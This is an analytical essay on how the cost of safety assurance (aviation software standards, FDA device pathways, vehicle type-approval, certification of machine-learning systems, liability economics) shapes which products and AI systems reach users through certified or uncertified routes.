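# The Economics of Assurance Cost and Its Effect on Which AI Systems Get Deployed

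## What assurance is and who requires it

The economics of assurance cost concerns which systems reach users, and by what route, when proof of safety is expensive. Assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its cost includes everything a developer gives up to obtain that evidence and get it accepted: direct spending, delay, and limits on the design and on later changes to it. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and cars have faced this cost for decades, under rules that differ mainly in whom the maker has to convince and when.

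### Certification, self-certification and safety cases

Certification is the formal acceptance of the evidence by a regulator or an authorised body. Outside bodies can do a fair amount of this work. According to its *Overview of Device Regulation*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accredited 12 organisations to carry out the primary review of 670 types of medical device. The FDA must issue a final decision within 30 days of their recommendation.

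Self-certification is the maker's own declaration that a product meets the rules. The maker must still follow the rules and will usually need test results to make the declaration honestly, but no outsider has to approve the product or accept those results before sale.

Under either system, a maker may work through a list of requirements. A safety case instead organises the evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators there moved from checking compliance with prescribed measures to setting goals. They reasoned that the firms building and running a system know best how to reach those goals, especially where technology changes faster than written standards.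 Britain's offshore oil industry and railways later adopted safety cases after fatal accidents.

Aircraft software offers a compact example. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), took DO-178C, the industry's guidance for airborne software, and wrote out the reasoning that it leaves implicit. For the least critical software that the guidance covers, the case runs roughly as follows:

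- The claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.
- The argument has two legs. Engineers have translated the requirements for the whole system faithfully into requirements for the software, and the finished code meets those software requirements. Both legs are necessary, because code can satisfy its written requirements perfectly and still do the wrong thing if the requirements were wrong.
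- The evidence consists of review records, test procedures and results, and data that trace each requirement through the work.

The case also depends on the assumption that a separate safety assessment of the whole system identified the hazards. If that assessment missed one, good test results for the software are not enough to support the claim.

In many places, Holloway and Graydon could write only that satisfying DO-178C's objectives is enough, because neither the standard nor its supporting documents explain why the listed evidence suffices. This gap bears on cost because a developer who has to write a safety case must supply that explanation, which a developer working from an accepted list can omit. Supplying it may be the hardest part of the work where nobody has yet agreed what counts as enough evidence. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, faces this problem in the safety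 cases it has been sketching for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time.

A safety case can also be a bad one. An older wording of the British defence standard on the subject defined a safety case as "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Holloway and Graydon dropped those adjectives because a case may be none of these things. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries have adopted them on face validity, without conclusive evidence that they work. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 warned that producing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Spending on assurance therefore does not guarantee safety.

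### Aircraft

An American manufacturer of conventional aircraft needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design of an aircraft and all its component parts. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. After the opening paperwork, the agency sets the "certification basis", the rules that the design has to meet. The applicant then drafts plans that specify which tests, analyses, inspections or simulations will show compliance with each regulation. The agency issues the type certificate only after prototypes have gone through FAA inspections and flight tests. Mass production also requires a production certificate, for which the FAA examines the factory and its quality system.

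The amount of evidence required for software on board an aircraft depends on its criticality level, which reflects the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. The DO-178C scale runs from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where a failure would have no effect and the guidance sets no objectives.

Equipment has its own approval process, based on technical standard orders (TSOs). A TSO is a minimum performance standard that the FAA sets for one type of article, such as an altimeter. A TSO authorization allows a company to manufacture the article to that standard and counts as approval of both design and production. Even with this authorization, installing the article requires a separate FAA approval, according to the FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)*, which involves showing that the article meets the airworthiness requirements of the particular aircraft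 model.

People can also fly without a type certificate. According to the FAA's *Special Airworthiness Certificates*, the agency issues experimental certificates for aircraft that have no type certificate, or that do not conform to the one they have, provided they are in a condition for safe operation. The eCFR's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates* lists the permitted purposes, which include research flights, air racing, sales demonstrations and the operation of amateur-built aircraft. The last of these covers a good deal of ordinary private flying. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification for Amateur-Built Aircraft*, an aircraft qualifies if individuals fabricated and assembled more than half of it for education and recreation. The operating rule reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR DECODED* requires the pilot of an experimental aircraft to tell each person on board that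 it is experimental.

Aviation also allows some self-certification. The FAA does not approve the design or production of light-sport aircraft, a category with its own, usually less strict, standards. According to the FAA's *MOSAIC Rule Frequently Asked Questions*, the manufacturer signs a statement that each new aircraft complies with industry standards that the FAA has accepted. The agency still issues an airworthiness certificate to each aircraft, and it may audit the first of a new model if it has the staff.

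### Medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, present minimal potential for harm, and most need no submission before sale. Class II devices carry a moderate risk, and most go through a process known as 510(k). Class III devices sustain or support life, are implanted, or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury, and most require premarket approval.

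In a 510(k), the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* lists the points of comparison: intended use, technological characteristics and, as needed, performance testing. Intended use is the purpose a maker claims for its product, and it often determines which rules apply. The company may not sell the device until the FDA sends a letter agreeing that the two are equivalent. The older device may have entered the market the same way, so a chain of equivalence can lead back to products on sale before May 28, 1976.

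Only some 510(k) submissions need clinical evidence. Premarket approval, which the FDA calls the most stringent type of submission, always does, and the company must give valid scientific evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use. For a novel device with no predecessor, the company can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to classify the device on the ground that controls short of premarket approval would be adequate. These different requirements give a company some reason to build a device that resembles an existing product, or to claim a more modest purpose for its device.

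### Cars and driving automation

The European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* contrasts Europe, where an authority must approve a type of car before anyone can sell it, with the United States, where no such approval is required. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a national approval authority grants type-approval by certifying that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the requirements. The authority can designate a laboratory or assessment body, called a technical service, to do the testing. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle it builds, declaring that the vehicle matches the approved type.

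In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for parts such as brake hoses, seat belts and airbags, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. NHTSA (2020) restated that the official test procedures govern the agency's own compliance testing. A manufacturer need not design a vehicle so that the agency can run those tests, which matters for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. A manufacturer whose design does not meet a standard can petition for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

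Most of these standards assume a human driver, and automation changes what that driver has to do. At Level 2, the human must supervise at all times, even while the car steers and controls its speed. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions but may hand control back to the human. At Level 4, it doesn't need a human to take over within its operating area. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles*, updated in July 2026, dates Level 2 in ordinary cars to the mid-2010s and Level 3 to 2021. Level 4 vehicles operate mostly as taxis in certain cities, including Phoenix and Los Angeles.

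The United States has no standard method for evaluating the safety of Level 2 to 4 driving automation. A car with conventional controls can meet the existing federal standards, and its maker can sell it without any federal assessment of how well the automation drives. European type approval does cover the automation, partly through a UN regulation on automated lane keeping.

### Checks before sale and control after it

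Type certificates, 510(k) letters and European type-approvals are forms of premarket control, in which someone checks the evidence before users get the product. Postmarket control begins once the product is in use. It includes recalls, compulsory incident reports and liability, where a court can make a company pay for harm its product caused.

All three industries have some oversight of products already in use. Medical device makers must tell the FDA when a product may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and must also report certain malfunctions. The FAA can issue airworthiness directives, which order the correction of an unsafe condition, even for light-sport aircraft whose designs it never approved.

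American car regulation relies most heavily on postmarket control. NHTSA's investigations generally take 4 to 18 months, and the manufacturer pays for any recall. Since 2021 manufacturers have also had to report crashes in which driving automation was active within 30 seconds of the event. According to a May 2026 NHTSA notice, companies must report some crashes within five days of learning of them and report others involving automated driving systems monthly.

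For a developer, premarket and postmarket costs differ mainly in timing and certainty. A developer pays premarket costs before the first sale, whether or not the product would ever have hurt anyone. Postmarket costs come later and rise steeply if something goes wrong, so a company that is short of cash or confident in its product may well prefer them. The public's interest is less clear. A check before sale can stop a defect before it injures anyone, while a recall usually waits for evidence from use. But widespread use can expose faults that no affordable test programme would have found.

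### The certified and uncertified channels

The certified channel is the route to users that requires assurance accepted under a formal regime. Type-certified aircraft and medical devices with premarket approval take this route. The uncertified channel is any lawful or tolerated route that does not require such acceptance, and it is used by experimental aircraft, wellness apps and general-purpose chatbots. The test is whether someone other than the maker must accept the evidence before users get the product. By that test, an ordinary American car reaches its buyer through the uncertified channel, even though it has to meet dozens of federal standards.

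An uncertified product may still be safe and lawful. The FDA lets companies sell elastic bandages without a submission, and the FAA permits experimental aircraft to fly. When a product lacks approval, no outsider has had to accept the evidence for it, but that evidence may still exist and be good. Industry reviews cited by the Congressional Research Service found 85% fewer injury-causing crashes than with human drivers over roughly 7 million miles of Level 4 driving, on American roads where no federal authority had approved the automation. The comparison is uncertain because those vehicles kept to limited areas, but the figure does not suggest that they were unsafe.

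Displacement is the movement of products or users from the certified to the uncertified channel when assurance costs rise. A company can cause it by redesigning a product or changing the purpose it claims, and users can cause it by buying a cheaper uncertified alternative. Abandoning a product is not in itself displacement, though some would-be buyers may turn to something uncertified. Whether displacement harms anyone depends on what they would have used otherwise. For example, the effect of an uncertified instrument on a pilot's safety depends on whether the pilot would otherwise have bought a certified one or flown without any.

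## Where the cost of assurance comes from

Much of the cost of a certified product is the time of engineers who produce evidence instead of features. They follow a rigorous process and record each step, run enough trials to show how rarely the product fails, and answer questions from independent reviewers. Assurance for conventional aircraft software relies mainly on this process. Assurance for systems that learn from data depends more on trials, and the number needed to show that a failure is very rare soon becomes unaffordable.

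### What each criticality level adds

Under DO-178C, requirements tracing starts at Level D, the lowest level with any objectives. It links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, a vendor's guide, describes links in both directions. Engineers follow them forward to check that every requirement has been implemented and tested, and backward to check that every line of code and every test has a requirement that justifies it. When a requirement changes, engineers must recheck everything linked to it.

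Hilderman, a consultant whose firm AFuzion trains and advises avionics companies, argues in *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* that Level D otherwise requires little beyond good commercial practice. Level C adds tests of the low-level requirements (the detailed statements from which programmers write code) and reviews of the design and code against written standards. It also requires measuring structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have exercised.

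The coverage demanded becomes stricter at each level. Suppose a program deploys an aircraft's thrust reversers only if the wheels are bearing weight and are also spinning:

- **Level C** requires the tests to execute every statement. One test, with both conditions true, does that here.
- **Level B** requires each decision to come out both ways, so engineers add a test in which the reversers stay stowed.
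- **Level A** requires what arc42, a software-architecture reference site, lists as modified condition/decision coverage. Engineers must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. That takes three tests here: one with both conditions true, and one with each condition false in turn.

A decision with ten conditions needs at least eleven tests at Level A, and engineers have to find inputs that produce the combination of conditions each test requires in the real program. They derive the tests from the requirements, so any code the tests don't reach suggests that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there.

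Higher levels also require more independent checks. DO-178C sets 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C and fewer than 30 at Level D. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but 30 of Level A's objectives require a check by someone other than the author, compared with 18 at Level B.

### Lines of code per day

A 2009 report for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, gives one of the few public estimates of what these differences cost. The report is no longer at its old web address, but Philip Koopman, a specialist in embedded software safety, has reproduced its ranges for industry experience with DO-178B, the previous version of the guidance. The last column below applies those ranges to a program of 50,000 lines.

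| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Lines per day | Working days for 50,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 3 to 12 | about 4,200 to 16,700 |
| B | Hazardous | 8 to 20 | 2,500 to about 6,300 |
| C | Major | 15 to 40 | about 1,300 to 3,300 |
| D | Minor | 25 to 64 | about 800 to 2,000 |

Koopman's copy gives the unit as source lines of code per day, without specifying whether that is per person or per team. It almost certainly means per person. A Brazilian company that finished Level A flight-control software in 2017 spent about 270,000 hours on roughly 170,000 lines, or five lines per person in an eight-hour day. The whole team, which averaged some 33 people, produced around 150 lines a day, far outside the range. Those hours covered requirements, design, reviews and testing as well as programming, and the team was largest during verification.

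On this reading, and assuming 220 working days a year, the 50,000-line program takes one engineer 19 to 76 years at Level A and 4 to 9 years at Level D. Level A therefore takes roughly five to eight times as long.

Rigour explains only part of that gap. Level A software often runs flight controls and has to respond within milliseconds, so it would probably be slower to write under any rules. The ranges also overlap, since a fast Level A team writes 12 lines a day and a slow Level B team writes 8. The Eurocontrol report also included less pessimistic cost models. The table is good evidence that highly critical software costs several times as much per line, but weaker evidence of how much of the difference DO-178C causes.

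### The claim that compliance adds 20 to 40%

Consultants and vendors often quote a much smaller number. In *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification*, Hilderman (2014) wrote that DO-178B had raised software certification costs by 20 to 40% and that DO-178C could raise them further. In the AFuzion paper, Hilderman puts the increase under DO-178C at 25 to 40% of initial software engineering costs. IBM's *DO-178C compliance* gives the same range as a possible increase over projects that do not have to comply.

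An increase of 40% and a fivefold difference between levels are compatible because they measure different things. Hilderman's baseline is software from an organisation at level 2 to 3 of CMMI, a five-step scale of how orderly a company's development process is, with high-quality financial and consumer software as examples. Such a company already plans, reviews, tests and controls versions of its code, so the percentage covers only what DO-178C adds. The Eurocontrol ranges have no baseline because they cover the whole effort.

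Koopman's own experience shows how much the baseline matters. Koopman estimates that well-run, experienced teams can write up to 16 lines a day of solid mission-critical software, on which no lives depend. Compared with that rate, a Level A team in the same table that writes 12 lines a day needs 33% more time per line, which is within the consultants' range. At 3 lines a day, it needs more than five times as long.

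Hilderman's figures also seem inconsistent. In the AFuzion paper, Level D costs 15% more than the baseline, and Level C takes 35% more effort than Level D. Together these put Level C about 55% above the baseline, before the additions at Levels B and A, yet the paper gives the overall increase as 25 to 40%. The lower range might describe an average project or a well-prepared client, but the paper does not explain the difference.

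Cost estimates also depend on what they include. Hilderman considers the step from Level B to Level A minor for software, since the hundredfold gain in reliability required at Level A has to come mainly from redundant hardware. The buyer of the finished system still pays for that hardware. Hilderman also claims that products developed under the standard have 80 to 90% fewer returns, which would recover some of the expense later.

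Synopsys, which sold code-analysis tools, put typical certification costs at $25 to $100 per line, and up to double that for the most critical code. For that typical range to be a 20 to 40% increase, the underlying software would have to cost about $60 to $500 per line, which is plausible for careful embedded work but much less so for an ordinary app. Consultants have an incentive to make compliance look affordable, while toolmakers have an incentive to make it look expensive without their tools.

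The 20 to 40% figure is therefore believable for a disciplined company working at the lower levels. It is a poor guide for a start-up that has never written traced requirements, or for anyone planning Level A software. Both would do better to budget from the absolute figures.

The counterpart for cars is ISO 26262, which grades safety functions from ASIL A (least demanding) to ASIL D (most demanding). Its requirements for testing and independence also increase with the grade, but there seems to be no public estimate of cost by grade as detailed as the Eurocontrol ranges. Even if the effort per line of code were the same, the cost per unit would differ because manufacturers build far more cars than aircraft. At an assumed $800 per engineer-day, a program that takes 10,000 days costs $8 million, which is $8,000 per aircraft if 1,000 are built and $8 per car if a million are built.

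Developers change their designs in response to these costs. DO-178B's objectives did not apply to hardware, and as Hilderman recounts, companies moved functions from software into hardware to avoid certifying the software. Regulators then applied a parallel standard, DO-254, to complex hardware.

### Independent review

Colleagues also check the work, but outside review adds costs that the developer can't fully control. Engineers have to prepare for each audit, attend it and resolve whatever the auditors find. Military Aerospace, writing about DO-254, calls this a key factor in how long a programme takes, and says military programmes typically need less effort because they tend to face less audit scrutiny. According to Synopsys, close scrutiny of the most critical code also makes the release date harder to predict. For a company with a fixed launch date or limited cash, that uncertainty may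 be a bigger problem than the cost of the auditors' time.

Each additional authority can add work even when all accept the same standard, because evidence that satisfies one may need changes for another. Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reported that certification costs at Rockwell Collins, a large avionics maker, had exceeded product development costs for the first time. It attributed this to the difficulty of getting approval in multiple countries and to increasingly integrated and connected cockpits. The ratio of certification to development costs was therefore far higher than 20 to 40%, though it probably covers more than software.

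### How many trials are enough

A developer can get more direct evidence by running the system many times and counting the failures. The cost of these trials depends on how rare a failure the developer needs to rule out.

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*pn*). To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *p*, the developer needs a clean run so long that a system failing at rate *p* would complete it with a probability of only 1 − *C*. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives:

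$$n = \frac{-\ln(1 - C)}{p}$$

At 95% confidence the numerator is almost exactly 3, so ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99% only increases the numerator to 4.6, which means about 4,600 trials. Ruling out rarer failures adds much more testing, because every tenfold reduction in *p* requires ten times as many trials.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study. The US traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A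 test that allowed one death would require about 435 million miles.

More common events take much less driving to assess. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million injury-free miles would support the equivalent claim. The 7 million miles of Level 4 driving behind the industry's injury comparison can therefore provide some evidence about injuries, but very little about deaths.

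The target is harder to meet in aviation, where regulators generally want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Under the formula, demonstrating this would require 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take 1,000 test rigs running continuously for more than 340 years.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot establish this level of reliability, and that the obvious shortcuts also fail. One is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as engineers fix bugs, but confirming that the trend continues to such low rates also requires impossibly long tests. Another is to have several teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. If each version failed independently once in 100,000 hours, two would rarely fail together. But programmers can make the same mistakes,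 and showing that the versions fail independently would take about as much testing as measuring the reliability directly.

This is a large part of why aviation relies on a rigorous development process. Under DO-178C, developers must trace requirements, show test coverage and have their work checked independently, but they don't have to demonstrate a numerical failure rate. The industry trusts that software built this way will fail rarely enough. That trust rests mostly on experience, and Holloway and Graydon had difficulty finding a written explanation of why the listed evidence is sufficient.

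The formula also makes the generous assumptions that the trials resemble real use, that they are independent, and that the system stays the same throughout. A significant update can undermine the evidence already gathered. Ten thousand video frames from one landing approach are closer to a single trial than to ten thousand. Good evidence about how engineers built the system can justify fewer trials, but then somebody has to argue how many fewer.

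### Why learned systems need more statistical evidence

A learned system, such as a neural network that recognises runways in camera images, gets its behaviour from examples. Nobody writes a requirement for each of its numerical weights, and usually nobody can say what a given weight is for. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers therefore can't provide the usual evidence that traces each requirement to the part of the system that implements it. Structural coverage, another usual form of evidence, also becomes meaningless, because every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree and a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

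The software that runs the network can still go through DO-178C, but that shows only that the aircraft's computer executes the network faithfully, not that the network can recognise a runway in low sun. To assess that, the developer needs examples that represent the conditions of use, correct labels for them, and enough test results to estimate how the network will perform on new inputs. This evidence is largely statistical, so the rarer failures must be, the more testing it takes to show that they are rare enough.

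European and US regulators accept this diagnosis. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told industry in 2021 that the main challenge was to guarantee that a system trained on samples would perform adequately on operational data it had not seen (Aviation Today, 2021). EASA (2026) still describes the behaviour of such systems as difficult to specify fully through requirements. The FAA, in *Technical Discipline*, holds that their safety cannot rest on traditional design assurance.

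### Aviation standards for machine learning

EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which extends the rigour of software development to the data and the training. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the guidance, developers must document how they collected and labelled the data, record how they produced each model version, and test the model on an independent dataset. They must also give quantified bounds on how well it generalises beyond its training examples, and show that moving it from the training computers to the aircraft's hardware has not degraded it. Developers must still do much of the conventional work, so most of this cost is additional.

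It is not obvious how to meet some of these objectives. EASA managed a research project, MLEAP, to find workable methods for three of the hardest: data representativeness, guarantees of generalisation, and robustness. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement of the final report, the project identified and assessed some methods and tools.

The main international standard in preparation is ARP6983, known in Europe as ED-324. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on the subject since 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the draft to models trained on labelled examples and then frozen before use, and bars its use above Level C. The committee presents the Level C limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

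Testing time also suggests that statistical evidence is affordable only up to about Level C. For large aircraft, regulators usually want major failures (Level C) to occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing this takes about 300,000 hours without such a failure, which 100 test rigs could complete in about four months. For hazardous failures (Level B), the target is less than once in 10 million hours, and the same rigs would need more than 30 years. These targets apply to whole systems, so a backup or an independent monitor can relieve the learned part of some of the burden.

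According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), developers have so far applied conventional assurance to learned systems only up to Level C and for select applications, such as classifying runway signs, because standard verification methods are insufficient at higher levels.

The FAA has started lower still and takes projects case by case. One pathfinder project was a Collins Aerospace function that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, using a compact neural network instead of a computationally heavy algorithm. Collins chose it partly because it rated only Level D, with the pilot free to ignore the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the company and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance. The function also suited statistical testing, because engineers could presumably use the conventional algorithm to generate correct answers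 cheaply. A network that recognises obstacles in fog has no such reference, so people have to collect and label the examples.

The two authorities still want slightly different evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The agency expects developers to set requirements for measurable properties such as expected error, statistical confidence and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to show that the deployed system meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for manufacturers, warn that if the authorities fail to agree, duplicated certification would probably make the technology too expensive to use.

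Agreement is taking time. The first SAE ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

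In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an American research report published the same month, still found uncertainty about how to certify learned systems with confidence. A company that wants to use a learned system in a Level A or B role cannot yet work out what the evidence would cost, because the authorities have not agreed on what evidence they would accept.

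## How a developer chooses between certifying, avoiding certification and giving up

A developer who knows what the evidence would cost can pay for it and seek certification, sell through the uncertified channel (often with a changed product), or drop the product. A simple model of this choice helps identify which developers a stricter rule will push out of the certified channel and whether their departure could leave users worse off.

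### The choice in symbols

Let *m* be the margin on each unit before assurance costs, and *Q* the number of units the developer could sell over the product's commercial life. The subscripts C and U stand for the certified and uncertified channels, since a product may sell in different numbers and at a different margin in each. The commercial life lasts *T* years, approval uses up the first *d* of them, and *K* is the fixed cost of assurance. *L* is the expected cost of liability and penalties from selling without certification, beyond any liability that a certified product would face. The profits are then:

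$$\Pi_C = m_C Q_C\left(1 - \frac{d}{T}\right) - K$$

$$\Pi_U = m_U Q_U - L$$

The developer takes the larger of the two if it is positive, and otherwise gives up.

Suppose a certified product would sell 40,000 units over ten years at a margin of $500 each, or $20 million in all. Approval takes up two of those years, which reduces the total to $16 million, and assurance costs $10 million, so the profit is $6 million. An uncertified version would sell 30,000 units at a margin of $200 each, or $6 million, and liability would cost $2 million. That leaves $4 million, so the developer certifies. The other rows of the table change one or two things at a time, with liability rising and falling with sales.

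| Case | Certified profit ($m) | Uncertified profit ($m) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 4 | Certify |
| Market three-quarters the size | 2 | 3 | Avoid certification |
| The same, with $3m more in expected penalties | 2 | 0 | Certify |
| Market half the size | −2 | 2 | Avoid certification |
| The same, with $3m more in expected penalties | −2 | −1 | Give up |
| Full-size market, product life of four years | 0 | 4 | Avoid certification |
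| Full-size market, expensive finance | 0.4 | 4 | Avoid certification |

Market size matters because *K* stays the same however many units the developer sells. Here, certification is the better choice only if the market is at least 83% of its original size. Between about 63% and 83%, the developer could certify at a profit but makes more by avoiding it. Below 63%, certification loses money.

Tougher enforcement can therefore push a developer back to certification in mid-sized markets, but in the smallest markets it can only remove the product.

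A short product life makes delay more expensive. If the same lifetime sales are spread over four years instead of ten, a two-year delay loses half of them. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, a study of American medical devices, assumes instead that a product keeps a fraction δ of its value each year, so a delay of *d* years leaves δ^*d* of the value. At δ = 0.9, the effective life is ten years and a two-year delay leaves 81% of the value, close to the 80% assumed here.

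The developer pays for assurance before the first sale, so the cost of financing matters. If a start-up's investors want 25% a year more than an established company's, a two-year wait raises a $10 million assurance cost to about $15.6 million. In Rogers's model, the cost of outside funding rises faster than the amount raised, and firms with less regulatory experience also wait longer for approval. A small newcomer may therefore pay considerably more than an established rival for the same certificate.

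Approval is certain in the model, but in practice a developer spends *K* even if the regulator refuses. With an 85% chance of approval, expected certified profit in the starting case falls from $6 million to $3.6 million, which makes avoiding certification more profitable.

### What makes a certificate worth buying

In the starting case, the certified version earns more than three times as much before costs. One likely reason for this premium is that buyers can't judge quality for themselves.

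Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, imagined used cars whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But only the owners know which cars are good. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer. Lowering the price drives out more of the good cars, so the average car on offer is always worth less to buyers than its price, and nobody trades. If both sides had the same information, even if it were poor, they would trade.

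A developer who has spent heavily on safety is like the owner of a good used car whose quality buyers can't see. A credible certificate lets buyers pay for that quality. Akerlof also lists guarantees, brand names and chains as remedies. Brands work partly because disappointed customers can stop buying, but that does little to deter harms so rare that few customers experience them. No individual buyer will see close to the 30,000 failure-free trials needed to rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000. A certificate should therefore be worth most when failures are rare and serious, and least when buyers can see the quality or already trust the maker.

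Some buyers may have to choose a certified product because a hospital's purchasing rules or an aircraft owner's insurance policy requires one. A developer cannot sell them an uncertified version. A few large purchasers with such requirements could sustain a market for certified products even if individual users cared little about certificates.

Certification may also give legal protection. Rogers explains that in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the US Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval blocks many claims under state law. Many devices that went through the 510(k) process had substantial protection in the 1990s, and some still do, but Class I devices do not. Rogers cites an estimate that product liability can cost American device makers up to 3.8% of their revenue, so for a company with thin margins this protection could offset much of the cost of certification. The protection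 also reduces the courts' power to hold makers of certified products liable.

### When liability can replace rules

If *L* always equalled the harm that a product was expected to do, developers would take that harm into account themselves, and there would be much less need for approval before sale. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation works better:

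- whether private parties or the authority know more about the risk
- whether those who cause harm could pay for all of it
- whether they would face a lawsuit at all
- what each system costs to administer.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked through the first three mathematically. A firm spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that would do harm *h*. The best outcome for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But a firm with assets *y*, whose victims sue with probability *q*, minimises something smaller:

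$$x + p(x)\,q\,\min(h, y)$$

Suppose an accident would do $50 million of harm, and a $200,000 safety measure would make it one percentage point less likely. The measure prevents $500,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. A firm with $5 million in assets and an even chance of being sued expects to save only $25,000, so it declines. A firm with the same chance of being sued but enough assets to pay in full expects to save $250,000, so it buys the measure. If the measure cost $300,000, the richer firm would also decline, because it expects to pay for only half of the harm.

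The regulator in Shavell's model knows the average risk but not each firm's, so it sets a single standard that is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Liability works better than regulation when firms can pay for the harm they cause, victims are likely to sue, and risks vary a lot from firm to firm.

Shavell finds that combining regulation with liability is best in cases between the extremes. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would under regulation alone, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. A lower standard should be cheaper to meet, which would reduce displacement. But if liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, the regulator gains nothing by lowering it.

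Liability is a weaker deterrent for small firms because they may be unable to pay for all the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Such firms take too little care and enter dangerous activities too readily. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes, a firm with few enough assets takes no care. A negligence rule works somewhat better because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability, which can make care worthwhile even for a firm that couldn't pay in full.

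According to *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution*, a firm that can't pay in full for the harm it causes may even spend too much on making accidents less likely, as a substitute for limiting the damage, because victims bear part of that damage.

A small start-up's limited assets cap *L*, and expensive finance raises *K*. Both push it towards the uncertified channel, which may therefore attract the firms that liability influences least. This is consistent with Rogers's finding that safety gains after deregulation were concentrated among larger device makers.

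Compulsory insurance can help, but only if insurers can observe how careful a firm is and set premiums to match. If they can't, a fully insured firm takes no care in Shavell's model. A minimum-asset requirement can exclude firms that could easily afford their expected losses. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage, but its expected losses are only about $100,000, so a $2 million requirement would exclude some operators who could cover them. Direct safety rules force firms to take care, but they don't charge firms for the harm they still cause, so too many firms may enter.

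### When a stricter rule raises total harm

Suppose 100,000 people use a certified product with a risk of 1 in 10,000, so 10 of them are harmed. A stricter rule halves the risk, but it also moves 20% of users to an uncertified alternative with a risk of 4 in 10,000. Of the 80,000 who stay, 4 are harmed, and of the 20,000 who leave, 8 are harmed, so the total rises from 10 to 12. These numbers are illustrative.

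In general, let *r*₀ be the risk of the certified product before the rule, *r*₁ its risk afterwards, *r*ᵤ the risk of the uncertified alternative, and *s* the share of users who move. Provided that the alternative is riskier than the improved product, total harm rises if:

$$s > \frac{r_0 - r_1}{r_U - r_1}$$

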